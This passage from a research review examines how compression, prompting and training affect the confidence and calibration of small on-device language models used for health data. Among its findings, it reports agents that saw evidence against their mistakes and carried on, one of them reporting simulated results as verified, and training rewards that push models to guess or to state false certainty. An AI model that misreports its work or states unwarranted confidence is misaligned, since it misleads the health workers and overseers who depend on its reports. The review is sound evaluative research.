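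The audit is also limited to one company's model, and the researchers did not record which build they tested. The build matters because Apple replaces its models. Apple's 2026 announcement of its third generation describes a new 3-billion-parameter model, whose answers human graders preferred on 45.6% of text prompts, against 23.3% for its predecessor's, and a 20-billion-parameter model for its most capable devices that uses only 1 to 4 billion parameters at a time. The three comparison models in the audit ran on remote servers. Changing how those three models sampled words moved their error rates by at most 3.5 points, and the Apple model remained the worst on calibration and invented answers.

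Near-constant confidence also appears in other models of this size. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, tested seven open models on 524 trivia questions, using a consumer graphics card. On average, the models stated at least 95% confidence for 91.7% of their answers, and two models never went below 50%. The AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, above the chance level of 0.5 because a few answers fell below the confidence ceiling. The mostly large commercial models that Michael and colleagues tested also stated high confidence, but it rose clearly with accuracy, especially in models that reason before answering.

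### How compression changes a model's probabilities

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), a study of the small model Gemma 3 4B, notes that token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones substantially better than stated confidence does. But developers usually compress a model to fit it on a phone, and this alters the probabilities.

The usual way to shrink a model is *quantization*, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit number, so the software rounds each parameter to one of the available values. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts a model of 3 billion parameters from about 6 gigabytes to about 1.5. Each rounding error is small, but the model combines many parameters to score each possible answer, and the errors shift those scores.

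In this invented example, the clinic assistant has to choose between "low oxygen" and "cold hand" for two patients. Its internal confidence in the higher-scoring answer follows from the gap between the two scores, as with SuffiCE's two letters:

| Patient | Is the answer right? | Gap at 16 bits | Confidence | Gap at 4 bits | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 2.0 | 88% | 1.0 | 73% |
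| B | no | 0.2 | 55% | 1.2 | 77% |

The assistant gives the same two answers before and after compression, so its accuracy doesn't change. However, the health worker could have used the confidence figures at 16 bits to pick out the answer to double-check, while if she relied on the figures at 4 bits, she would double-check the answer for the wrong patient.

In *Bigger or Cheaper?*, Ferdous (2026) measured this effect in Qwen2-VL, a family of models that answer questions about images. The study compared three versions that fit on a 16-gigabyte graphics card: the 2-billion-parameter model at 16 bits and at 4 bits, and the 7-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. Each version had to name the food in 100 photographs, choosing from four options. Ferdous also damaged every photograph in six ways that resemble faults in phone pictures, such as blur, low light and glare, at three levels of severity.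 With the undamaged originals, this made 19 conditions and 5,700 answers across the three versions.

| Average over 19 conditions | 2 billion, 16-bit | 2 billion, 4-bit | 7 billion, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.4% | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| Replies with a readable stated confidence | 99% | 64% | 100% |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| AUROC of internal confidence | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

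Compressing the smaller model lowered its accuracy by less than two points, but the AUROC of its internal confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.80, a drop that a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed.

The format of the replies may explain part of that fall. The prompt asked for an answer line and a confidence line, but the compressed model often wrote just the name of the food. In such a reply, the probability of the first token also reflects how likely the model was to skip the requested format, which is unrelated to the photograph. Ferdous took internal confidence from both kinds of reply, so the 0.80 mixes two slightly different measurements. The individual AUROC figures are also uncertain because there were only around ten errors per condition.

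A developer who used expected calibration error (ECE) to choose a confidence signal would have chosen the wrong one. In the uncompressed model, stated confidence had an ECE of 1.1 points and internal confidence had an ECE of 5.3 points. Stated confidence scored better only because it stayed near 90%, which was also about the model's accuracy.

### A threshold set in good light

An offline assistant needs a fixed rule for when to answer. For each 4-bit model, Ferdous set the internal confidence threshold at which it would answer 90% of the undamaged photographs, then applied the same threshold to the damaged ones.

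| Model | Photographs | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Wrong answers given, as a share of all photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, 4-bit | undamaged | 90% | 98% | 2% |
| 2 billion, 4-bit | severe low light | 48% | 88% | 6% |
| 2 billion, 4-bit | severe glare | 65% | 82% | 12% |
| 7 billion, 4-bit | undamaged | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| 7 billion, 4-bit | severe low light | 39% | 100% | 0% |
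| 7 billion, 4-bit | severe glare | 44% | 100% | 0% |

Both models answered fewer of the damaged photographs, as they should. But the smaller one still answered too many, and under severe glare it gave wrong answers with confidence above the threshold on 12 photographs in 100. A clinic that had tested it only on good photographs would expect 2 such errors in 100.

None of the larger model's 39 answers above the threshold was wrong, which is encouraging but still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7%. Without a threshold, its accuracy fell to 80% in severe low light, and Ferdous recommends checking an image's quality before giving it to the model. His photographs showed food, and the right answer was always among the model's four options. A health worker who photographs a rash in a dim room has no such list, so a threshold will probably work less well for her.

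### How far the compression result holds for text

The effect on text models is less regular. In *Quantized Can Still Be Calibrated*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2025) compressed three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to 4 bits with two common methods. They tested the models on science and common-sense questions and measured confidence both from token probabilities and from the figure the model stated. The Brier score got worse in 21 of the 24 comparisons. With a second measure of calibration included, 41 of 48 results got worse. The size of the change depended heavily on the model. Llama 3.1 8B's Brier score rose by up to 48%, while Mistral 7B's never changed by more than 3%.

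Zhong and colleagues found that compressed models tended to be less confident when they were right and more confident when they were wrong. Compression worsened calibration in Qwen2.5 models ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, so using a larger model did not prevent the problem. They tried to correct it by adding a short trained input before each question, which reduced calibration error in 38 of 48 measurements but made it much worse in some of the Qwen measurements.

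A second study by Cacioli, *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026), found little loss from milder compression. Cacioli ran Llama 3 8B on the same 3,000 trivia questions at about 5 bits and at 16 bits. The AUROC of the model's internal confidence, averaged over four subjects, was 0.66 at 5 bits and 0.67 at 16. The ranking of the subjects also stayed the same, with arts highest and science lowest.

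However, the M-ratio, another measure on the same answers, changed substantially. It compares how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with how well it should, given the difficulty of the questions. Arts had the lowest M-ratio of the four subjects at 5 bits (0.61) and the highest at 16 bits (1.54). A developer who used the M-ratio to find a model's weak subjects before compression could work on the wrong ones.

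Cacioli's and Ferdous's results are compatible because they differ in number of bits, model size and type of question. No one has varied these one at a time, so it is unclear which made compression so much more damaging for the photographs.

How developers compress a model and read its confidence may matter as much as whether they compress it. Some compression methods use sample text to decide how to round the parameters. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) proposes choosing that text so that the compressed model keeps the original's confidence and its tendency to decline questions. In *Towards Uncertainty-Aware Low-Bit Quantized LLMs for On-Device Inference*, Sparrenberg, Schneider and colleagues (2025) restrict the model to a single token from a short list, such as "yes" and "no", and compute confidence from the scores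 of those tokens alone. This avoids replies in different formats. They tested Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters at 2, 4, 6 and 8 bits and found 4 bits best overall. Even the smallest model is large for a phone, and the method only works for questions with a fixed set of answers.

### How the prompt and the scoring change the result

Researchers publish two different measures of a model's confidence under the same name. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.30 and "no" 0.10, with the remaining 0.60 spread over other ways to begin a reply. Its confidence in "yes" is 30% if the developer uses the raw probability, but 75% if the developer divides it by the total for the two permitted answers.

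*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee) measured how much such choices matter. Its main comparison tested five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on five sets of questions, with five prompts each. Switching between the two definitions changed the ECE by 15 points on average. The largest change was from 89 points to 7, for Mistral 7B on a test of whether film reviews are positive. Dividing by the total can also make a signal more useful. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) found that it raised Gemma 3 4B's average AUROC from 0.54 to 0.75, but made almost no difference for GLM-4 9B.

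Scoring errors can make models look much less accurate than they are. When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked the models to reason step by step on a set of science questions, average accuracy seemed to drop from 80% to 14%. Their program was reading the first character of each reply as the chosen option, but the replies now began with words such as "Let" or "First". When the same replies were rescored with a program that looked for the final answer, measured accuracy rose to 76%.

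Stated confidence also depends on the wording of the prompt. When asked for a decimal between 0 and 1, Mistral 7B gave a usable figure for 0.2% of the film reviews with one version of the question and for at least 94% with three others. In Cacioli's trivia study, accuracy on the trivia questions themselves fell below 5% in five of the seven models when the prompt offered ten verbal categories of confidence, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", apparently because the instructions about confidence disrupted the answering.

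Some results hold despite these changes. On MMLU-Pro, a hard exam with ten options per question, Karmakar and Chatterjee's five models were right 16% to 29% of the time. When the prompt asked for confidence as a decimal, their stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above their accuracy. It was still far too high when the prompt asked for a percentage, although Llama 3.2 3B's excess shrank from 60 points to 32. On easier questions, stated confidence was often about as well calibrated as token probability, or better. So the overconfidence is real, but its size on one test with one prompt is a poor guide to how large it will be when a health worker uses the model.

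### Training that rewards sure answers

After a model's initial training on large amounts of text, developers train it on example answers and use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to produce more of the answers that earn a high score. Models learn much of their behaviour in this later training, and several of its features favour confident answers.

One reason is that most benchmarks give "I don't know" zero points, the same as a wrong answer, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out. A guess with a 25% chance of being right earns 0.25 points on average, so a developer who trains for high scores is training the model to guess. Another reason is that answers are scored by a *reward model*, a second model that learns to imitate human preferences. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites research in which reward models preferred confident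 answers whether or not they were correct.

To compare training methods, Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B, a model that could run on a good phone, in three ways on the same data from seven question sets. They measured the model's internal confidence.

| Version of Qwen3 4B | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 78.2% | 0.81 | 16.3 |
| Further training on correct example answers | 82.0% | 0.88 | 3.4 |
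| Further reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.81 | 13.5 |
| Further training on pairs of better and worse answers | 81.3% | 0.79 | 11.7 |

Their explanation is that training on examples teaches the model to match how often each answer occurs, while the two reward-based methods keep pushing probability towards whichever answer scores slightly better. The released model's confidence was indeed bunched at the extremes, so raising a threshold from 10% to 90% increased the share of trivia questions that fell below it only from 25% to 31%. After training on examples, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%, which gives a developer much more control over when the assistant answers.

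The experiment is better evidence for the repair than for the cause. The released model had already gone through reinforcement learning, and neither reward-based method made its ECE worse. However, the repair used examples from the same seven sets as the test, so it might not carry over to questions from a clinic. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) provides some of the missing evidence for the cause, reporting that models' confidence and overconfidence both increased during reinforcement learning on mathematics. But those models were already badly overconfident on mathematics, with an ECE above 30 points, so this kind of training worsens a problem that exists without it.

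A developer can also include confidence in the reward. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained three models of 2 to 4 billion parameters to give an answer and a confidence $c$ together. With the ordinary reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $c$ has no effect on the score, so nothing discourages the model from always writing "99%". An alternative based on the Brier score pays $1-(1-c)^2$ for a right answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the average reward is

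$$p\,\big[1-(1-c)^2\big] - (1-p)\,c^2 = 2pc - c^2$$

The reward is highest when $c = p$, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The reward at that point is $p^2$, so more accurate answers still get a higher reward.

Too heavy a penalty for poor calibration can make a model less accurate. If the developer doubles the penalty, the best available reward becomes $p(2p-1)$, which is negative whenever the chance of being right is below one half. The model then does better by giving up and stating zero confidence, which earns a reward of zero. Tan and colleagues saw this happen when they gave Qwen2.5 3B questions with supporting documents. They had removed two of the documents at random, so some questions lacked the evidence needed to answer them. On the hardest of these, accuracy was 21% with the ordinary reward, 20% with the Brier reward and 10% with the doubled penalty.

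In most tests, the ordinary reward produced the most overconfident model, while the Brier reward produced much better calibration at nearly the same accuracy. Models small enough to run on a phone can therefore learn to state useful confidence, at least on the kinds of questions they trained on.

### Size, compression or training?

Compression cannot be the main reason small models' stated confidence is unreliable. Karmakar and Chatterjee ran their models at 16 bits and still found them far too confident on hard questions, and Ferdous's uncompressed model had an AUROC of only 0.56.

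*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) finds that the typical stated confidence is between 80% and 100% at every model size it tests, so larger models are better calibrated mainly because they are right more often. Training is the only one of the three factors that researchers have used to change stated confidence directly without changing the model's size.

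Internal confidence follows a different pattern, with gains from model size that vary widely. In Ferdous's tests on photographs, going from 2 to 7 billion parameters at 4 bits raised its AUROC from 0.80 to 0.98. Xie and colleagues found far smaller gains on text, where AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.79 between Gemma 3 4B and 12B and barely changed between Qwen3 4B and 30B. ECE was 5 to 10 points lower for the larger model in both pairs. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) also reports that the benefit of size varies greatly with the model and how confidence is measured.

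The Apple audit cannot separate these causes. Apple (2025) reports compressing its on-device model of about 3 billion parameters to 2 bits, fewer than in any of the models that Ferdous, Zhong or Cacioli tested. Apple also used quantization-aware training, which accounts for rounding during training and may avoid some of the damage that later compression causes. Measuring how much each step contributes would require testing the same model before and after compression, and before and after reinforcement learning.

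In Ferdous's comparison, the larger model at 4 bits beat the smaller one at 16 bits on both accuracy and confidence, which gives some guidance to a developer who has to choose now. But 7 billion parameters take up about 3.5 gigabytes even at 4 bits. That is more than the larger of the two word-game models Oliveira describes, which needs a phone with 8 gigabytes of memory.

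## What models do with sparse, missing or false readings

The tests of compression and training mostly used questions with complete and accurate information. An offline assistant may have to work from three days of phone data, a patient history with a gap, or readings from a sensor that has slipped on the finger. Researchers have tested models on sparse, missing and false data, but seldom on a phone or with a live sensor.

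### Explaining an unusual day

A sleep tracker can record that someone slept less than usual, but not why. In *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how far language models go beyond the data when asked for the reason. They call an explanation *epistemic overreach* when it implies more than the available evidence can justify. Such an explanation may still be true. Exam stress may have kept a student awake, but sleep and step counts give a model no grounds for saying so.

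The researchers used records from three studies of US college students: StudentLife, GLOBEM and CollegeExperience. They picked 829 days on which a student's activity, sleep or mood was at least one standard deviation below that student's recent average. If the values follow a bell curve, about one day in six would count as unusual by this definition, so many of these days may have had no special cause.

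For each day, a model received a three-day record at one of three levels of detail. The core level contained activity, sleep and mood, where available. The second level added phone use and signs of social contact, such as calls. The third added wider context. In StudentLife this included the student's own classes and deadlines, while in the other two datasets it was location and the university's academic calendar.

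Three models wrote the explanations: Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B, which can run on local hardware, and GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model that runs on the company's servers. An *open* prompt asked what may have contributed to the unusual day. An *evidence-bounded* prompt asked the same but told the model to use only the listed evidence, treat blanks as missing data and propose only causes it could trace to the record. Combining 829 days, three levels of detail, three models and two prompts gave 14,922 explanations.

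Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked each explanation for 16 possible faults. There are three each for unsupported causes, gaps in the data, excessive confidence, and unsupported diagnoses or states of mind, and four for the timing of events. The overreach score is the share of the 16 faults that this model found.

With the open prompt, the average score was 0.168 in StudentLife, 0.139 in GLOBEM and 0.142 in CollegeExperience, or slightly more than two faults per explanation. Unsupported causes were the most common fault, and the judge found 39% of the possible ones in StudentLife, 30% in GLOBEM and 33% in CollegeExperience. The rates were 23% to 26% for excessive confidence, 17% to 22% for unsupported diagnoses and states of mind, below 4% for ignored gaps and close to zero for timing. So the models usually described the data correctly and then added a cause such as stress, fatigue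 or social withdrawal.

### Six hours of sleep

On one of the CollegeExperience days, a student slept 6.0 hours, about one standard deviation below the student's average, and activity was slightly below average. The statements in this table are invented examples of how much an assistant could claim from that record.

| Statement to the student | What the record supports |
|---|---|
| "You slept 6 hours." | Observed |
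| "That is less than usual for you." | Follows from the student's earlier nights |
| "You were also a little less active." | Observed, but within the normal range |
| "You slept badly because you were less active." | Unsupported cause |
| "You may be stressed." | Unsupported state of mind |

The last statement overreaches despite the word "may". Zhu and colleagues point out that a hedged claim still overreaches if the record contains no evidence for it. With the bounded prompt, Llama listed the values, noted that sleep was lower than usual and assigned no cause, so its overreach score was zero. To assign a cause, it would have needed evidence such as the student's own note that a fire alarm had gone off at 3 a.m.

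One GLOBEM record listed 25.67 hours of sleep for a single day, which the data processing had flagged as unusually poor sleep. The obvious explanation is a recording or processing error. GPT-5 nano, using the open prompt, described the value as abnormal for the student and suggested causes that the record did not support. It scored 0.375. None of the 16 faults covers accepting an impossible number, so the audit did not measure how often models do this.

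### Why more data did not reliably help

The table's three middle columns give the open-prompt scores as the record becomes more detailed. The last two columns compare the prompts across all levels of detail.

| Model | Dataset | Core data | With phone use and contact | With wider context | Open prompt, overall | Bounded prompt, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | StudentLife | 0.123 | 0.117 | 0.123 | 0.121 | 0.066 |
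| Llama 3.2 3B | GLOBEM | 0.123 | 0.023 | 0.016 | 0.054 | 0.042 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | CollegeExperience | 0.131 | 0.123 | 0.016 | 0.090 | 0.060 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | StudentLife | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.159 | 0.170 | 0.148 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GLOBEM | 0.177 | 0.143 | 0.144 | 0.155 | 0.127 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | CollegeExperience | 0.169 | 0.151 | 0.090 | 0.137 | 0.128 |
| GPT-5 nano | StudentLife | 0.211 | 0.208 | 0.223 | 0.214 | 0.080 |
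| GPT-5 nano | GLOBEM | 0.193 | 0.213 | 0.215 | 0.207 | 0.080 |
| GPT-5 nano | CollegeExperience | 0.194 | 0.207 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.082 |

Extra evidence did not reduce GPT-5 nano's overreach in any of the datasets. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to data that can be detailed enough to suggest a story but not conclusive enough to support it. If a student slept badly the night before an assignment was due, the deadline seems an obvious cause, but the record doesn't show that the student stayed up to work. The researchers note that StudentLife, the only dataset with individual classes and deadlines, had the highest average score.

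The results fit this explanation only partly. With core data alone, the three datasets had almost the same average score (between 0.164 and 0.170), and the gap grew as the records became more detailed. But most of that gap came from Llama, whose score fell to 0.016 in two datasets and did not fall in StudentLife. The audit did not test why, but one possibility is that a small model given a long record mostly recites it. Developers should therefore measure how adding data affects the particular model they use, rather than assume that it will make explanations safer.

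Context can also help. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* reports that adding the patient's clinical details reduced the share of answers with invented findings, though only from 81% to 67%. A patient's history narrows down what a scan is likely to show, whereas knowing about a deadline seldom explains why someone slept badly.

### What a stricter prompt achieved

The bounded prompt reduced the average overreach score by 42% in StudentLife (to 0.098), 40% in GLOBEM (to 0.083) and 37% in CollegeExperience (to 0.090). However, GPT-5 nano accounted for between two thirds and three quarters of the total reduction. For Llama and Qwen together, the score fell by only 17% to 26%, which is the more relevant range for an on-device assistant.

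In some conditions, the stricter prompt made the explanations slightly worse. On the GLOBEM records with phone use and contact, Llama's score rose from 0.023 to 0.038, or about one extra fault in every four explanations. The bounded prompt was also better at removing causes and diagnoses than at making the tone less confident.

The comparison may understate how much a model overreaches without guidance. Zhu and colleagues' open prompt already included mild reminders to separate observations from interpretations and to flag weak evidence, so an app without those reminders could do worse. The researchers also asked for contributing factors, which invites speculation, although a real user would probably ask for the same thing.

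The results depend heavily on the judge, Claude. Two of the researchers independently scored 100 explanations and agreed 75% of the time on whether an explanation contained any overreach. They agreed on individual faults 86% of the time, but most faults are absent from most explanations, so two people marking faults at random at about the judge's average rate of 12% would agree 79% of the time. The researchers did not compare either person's scores with Claude's. Random scoring errors average out over thousands of explanations, but a consistent bias would remain. For example, a judge that is lenient towards hedged wording would favour the bounded prompt, which calls for hedges.

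The audit cannot give a calibration figure because nobody knows what caused the events on these days. It measures whether an explanation had enough evidence, so an unsupported guess counts as a fault even if it is correct.

*LLM-Enhanced Wearables for Comprehensible Health Guidance in LMICs* (2026) describes an assistant that uses GPT-4o mini to estimate heart rate and blood oxygen from 4-second segments of sensor data, each covering about four or five heartbeats at rest. The model returned a number for every segment, which the paper lists as a strength. The model's heart-rate estimates were off by an average of 12 beats per minute, compared with 22 for a conventional algorithm. But if the assistant never declines a segment, the wearer needs some other way to find out which signals were too poor to use.

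### Warnings about missing information

A developer might try warning a model about gaps in a patient's history. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tested such warnings in *When Confidence Fails*, using 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They ran three OpenAI models on the company's servers and 4-bit versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on their own hardware. Each model had to choose one of four options and state its confidence.

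The researchers asked every question four times, once without a warning and three times with increasingly strong ones. The mildest said that some clinical details might be incomplete. The strongest said that the information might be insufficient for a fully certain diagnosis and told the model to answer cautiously if unsure.

| Model | Accuracy, no warning | Confidence, no warning | Accuracy, strongest warning | Confidence, strongest warning |
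|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 83.6% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 80.4% | 89.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 68.2% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.0% | 90.8% | 75.0% | 89.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 49.6% | 97.1% |

Tahermazandarani and colleagues are too harsh in interpreting the steady confidence as a failure to account for uncertainty. The warnings were false, because the researchers had left the clinical text as it was. Accuracy barely changed, so a calibrated model should have kept about the same confidence, as GPT-5 did. GPT-5's confidence was 1 to 4 points below its accuracy in all four conditions, so it was slightly underconfident.

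The other four models were overconfident without any warning, and adding warnings did little to correct this. Mistral's answers were right half the time, but its stated confidence was close to complete certainty throughout. A fixed warning in an on-device assistant's prompt that the data may be incomplete is therefore unlikely to lower its confidence enough to match its accuracy.

### Removing the correct option

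In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the correct option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and counted that as the right choice.

| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Average stated confidence | Average internal confidence | Wrong answers given at high confidence, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 69.1% | not available | 18.6% |
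| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 86.3% | 88.3% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36.8% | 87.1% | 91.3% | 42.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.6% | 97.0% | 28.0% | 82.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.8% | 99.8% | 65.7% | 76.0% |

The study's figures for Llama are slightly inconsistent. It reports that Llama gave wrong answers with high confidence (above 80%) on 82.8% of questions, but elsewhere puts all of Llama's wrong answers at 79.8% of questions. The difference is too small to affect the comparison with the other models.

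GPT-5 was the most accurate model in the first experiment, but it chose a wrong option four times in five in this one, though its confidence fell from about 81% to 69%. Withholding every answer at or below 80% confidence would have stopped 77% of GPT-5's wrong answers but hardly any of Llama's. The same threshold would probably have withheld many of GPT-5's right answers on ordinary questions too, because its average confidence on those was close to 80%.

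Llama's internal confidence was 28%, much lower than its stated confidence of 97%. An even split across four options would be 25%, so its token probabilities hardly favoured the answer it chose. The study's tables give no internal confidence for the original questions, so they don't show whether internal confidence fell when the right answer was removed.

Removing the correct answer from the options is a poor way to simulate missing patient data. The question still contains every clinical detail, so a doctor who knows the answer would say it isn't listed. The option "insufficient information" is literally false, and a knowledgeable model might reject it for that reason and pick the closest remaining option. This could partly explain GPT-5's result. The experiment measures whether a model will reject a list of options, much as the false-premise questions in the Apple audit measured whether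 it would reject the question.

That ability still matters to the health worker. If her app limits the model to choosing asthma, pneumonia or heart failure, the model can't report that the patient's hand is cold. The experiment suggests that most models would pick one of the three diseases.

Removing the clinical evidence itself is a better test of missing data, as in Li and colleagues' evidence states and *ClinDet-Bench*. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) recommends keeping questions that turn out to be unanswerable and changing the correct answer to "not applicable", while limiting how often a model may decline answerable ones. It describes an audit of medical calculation questions, one of which applied a correction for high blood sugar to a patient whose blood sugar was low.

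Software that reads several sensors can usually detect when one has stopped reporting. In *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities*, Moayedikia (2026) argues that a model should account for the missing sensor when it estimates its confidence. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' requirement that confidence follow the evidence.

### Wrong values that look normal

A disconnected sensor may produce an error message, while one on a cold finger produces a number that looks normal. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared these two kinds of failure in AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. The 24 tasks involved simulated systems such as a file store, a travel booking service and a vehicle's controls. Kraishan introduced one fault into a run and checked whether the agent treated the result as a problem.

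Three of the four faults produced explicit errors: a tool timed out, disappeared or rejected a renamed setting. The fourth made the tool return a believable but wrong result, such as a number that was 20% to 60% off or a list with an item missing. Six models, including versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, completed 1,920 trials.

| Condition | Agent treated the result as a problem |
|---|---|
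| No fault | 26.8% |
| Wrong but believable value | 58.8% |
| Explicit error | 91.3% |

The agents did notice some of the wrong values, since they reported a problem about twice as often when a value was wrong as when nothing was. But their frequent false alarms limit how useful their warnings would be. If an assistant at the clinic had the same rates and 5% of its readings were false, then out of 1,000 readings it would flag 29 of the 50 false ones and 255 of the 950 good ones. Only about one warning in ten would be justified, and the assistant would miss 21 false readings.

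An oximeter's errors could be harder to catch than the ones Kraishan's agents faced. If a cold finger lowers a reading from 96% to 88%, the reading is only about 8% off. Kraishan's agents could also sometimes check a value against something else they knew, such as a fuel level against the size of the tank, but a single oxygen reading can't be checked that way.

An instruction to check every result did not help the two Claude models Kraishan tested it on, whose detection of wrong values went from 60.6% to 59.6%. A short disclaimer did improve detection in an earlier faulty-calculator experiment that Kraishan cites. The model in that experiment only had to judge one result, whereas Kraishan's agents had to notice the fault during a longer task. A health worker might therefore get a better response by asking a model to assess one suspicious reading than by expecting it to notice the problem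 unprompted.

Models that reason at length before answering noticed faults 9 points less often than the ordinary model from the same family, but they changed their next action more often and completed the tasks about equally well. Kraishan used a language model to judge whether an agent had noticed a fault, and its judgments matched a human's in 86% of 92 trials. An agent that noticed a fault but didn't mention it counted as having missed it.

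Models sometimes notice a contradiction but don't act on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed agent runs. In 68 of them, the agent had received evidence against its mistake before the consequences appeared. It acted on that evidence in 7 runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on unchanged in 19. One agent, for example, noted that some distances were simulated and still reported the results as verified. Because all of these runs failed, they do not show how often agents catch such mistakes in time.

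Models can also overlook errors in medical and technical documents. *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* describes this problem in radiology reports. *PhysDox* (2026) tested whether models could spot measurement plans that cannot work physically. In one plan, an aluminium plate stood between a radar sensor and the person whose vital signs it was supposed to measure, and the model missed the problem. The rest of the plan described standard equipment and processing steps, which made it look competent. Models also wrongly rejected about one in five valid plans, so simply making them more suspicious would risk more of these false rejections.

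### When the sensor and the user disagree

The health worker might tell the assistant that the patient is breathing comfortably while the oximeter gives a low reading. In *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems*, Zhang, Qin and Chen (2026) tested whether models follow the sensor or the user in such conflicts. They wrote 252 cases in which sensor data supported the correct one of four answers and a user's statement supported a wrong one.

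The cases differed in how readable the sensor data was. Some had raw motion measurements, such as an average acceleration of 0.2801, while others had a log of household sensors with room names. The health cases had labels and a personal baseline, such as a resting heart rate of 95 beats per minute compared with a usual 65.

| Model | Motion data: followed the user | Household log: followed the user | Health data: followed the user | Health data: followed the sensor | Health data: chose neither |
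|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 100% | 90% | 15% | 55% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 83% | 12% | 5% | 83% |
| GLM-4 9B | 100% | 92% | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| Qwen3 35B | 99% | 63% | 10% | 52% | 38% |

Zhang, Qin and Chen conclude that models prioritize users' statements over numerical sensor data. They attribute this mainly to the format of the data and less to a habit of agreeing with people. As evidence, they note that their version of Llama also sided with the user on the motion data, even though it had not gone through the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and please users.

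A simpler explanation is that the models could not interpret the sensor data. Two of them, Qwen3 4B and Llama, also received the sensor data without a user statement, and they chose the right answer only 29% to 41% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. If a model can't interpret the acceleration figures, the user's statement is the only evidence it has, and following it is reasonable. The models did not answer well from the health data either. Averaged over the four models, 34% of the choices matched the sensor, and many matched neither source.

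The proposed fix supports this interpretation. Weakening the influence of the user's statement inside the model raised accuracy on the motion cases from almost zero to between 22% and 28%, about what guessing would achieve, so the model stopped following the user but still did not use the sensor. Rewriting the numbers as descriptions raised Llama's overall accuracy from 4% to 16% and left Qwen3 4B's unchanged at 15%.

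Stronger models can read records from wearable devices much better than weaker ones. *WearableQA* (2026) tested 14 models on 4,084 multiple-choice questions about real records from 200 people. Scores ranged from 20% to 73%, and guessing would give 10%. A developer should therefore check that a model can interpret a sensor's output before testing how it handles conflicting information.

Models may also favour text for reasons unrelated to its reliability. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) suggests that during training, a model learns to rely on whichever input best predicts the expected answer, which in question answering is often the text. The *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) tested models that accept text, video and sound. Their most common factual error was to follow corrupted text when the video and sound were intact. When most of the inputs were corrupted,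 models often produced a confident story instead of declining to answer.

A system could try to handle bad readings by giving less weight to inputs it is unsure about. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) tested that method in three systems that combine text with other signals. Damaged inputs made the systems confidently wrong instead of uncertain, so weighting inputs by confidence worked no better than ignoring confidence. These were not chat assistants, but an oximeter on a cold finger creates the same problem, because its reading can be wrong without looking uncertain.

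Zhang, Qin and Chen's cases cannot show which source an assistant should trust. Sensors fail, and a health worker who can see that a patient is breathing comfortably may be right when the oximeter is wrong. A fair test would include cases where the sensor is right and cases where the person is, and reward the model for telling them apart. It would also record the model's confidence, which neither their study nor Kraishan's did.

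### An offline simulation of intensive care

The 2025 survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* lists sensor malfunctions, such as a distorted lens or a drifting motion sensor, among the causes of agents' errors. But few studies have directly tested how a language model responds when its only sensor is faulty.

The closest study, the single-author *Behavioral Safety and Context Retention of Large Language Models* (2026), ran 23 models locally and offline through 24 hours of data from an invented intensive-care patient. At several points, the data included an abnormal reading that did not fit the patient's condition. The models should have suspected the measurement, but more than half started an inappropriate treatment instead.

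The simulation ended with an order for an antibiotic that the patient must not receive because of a life-threatening penicillin allergy documented in the record. Fourteen models refused the order and nine complied. Only two of the fourteen cited the patient's record. The other twelve may have failed to retain the allergy information and refused for a more general reason, or they may have retained it without mentioning it.

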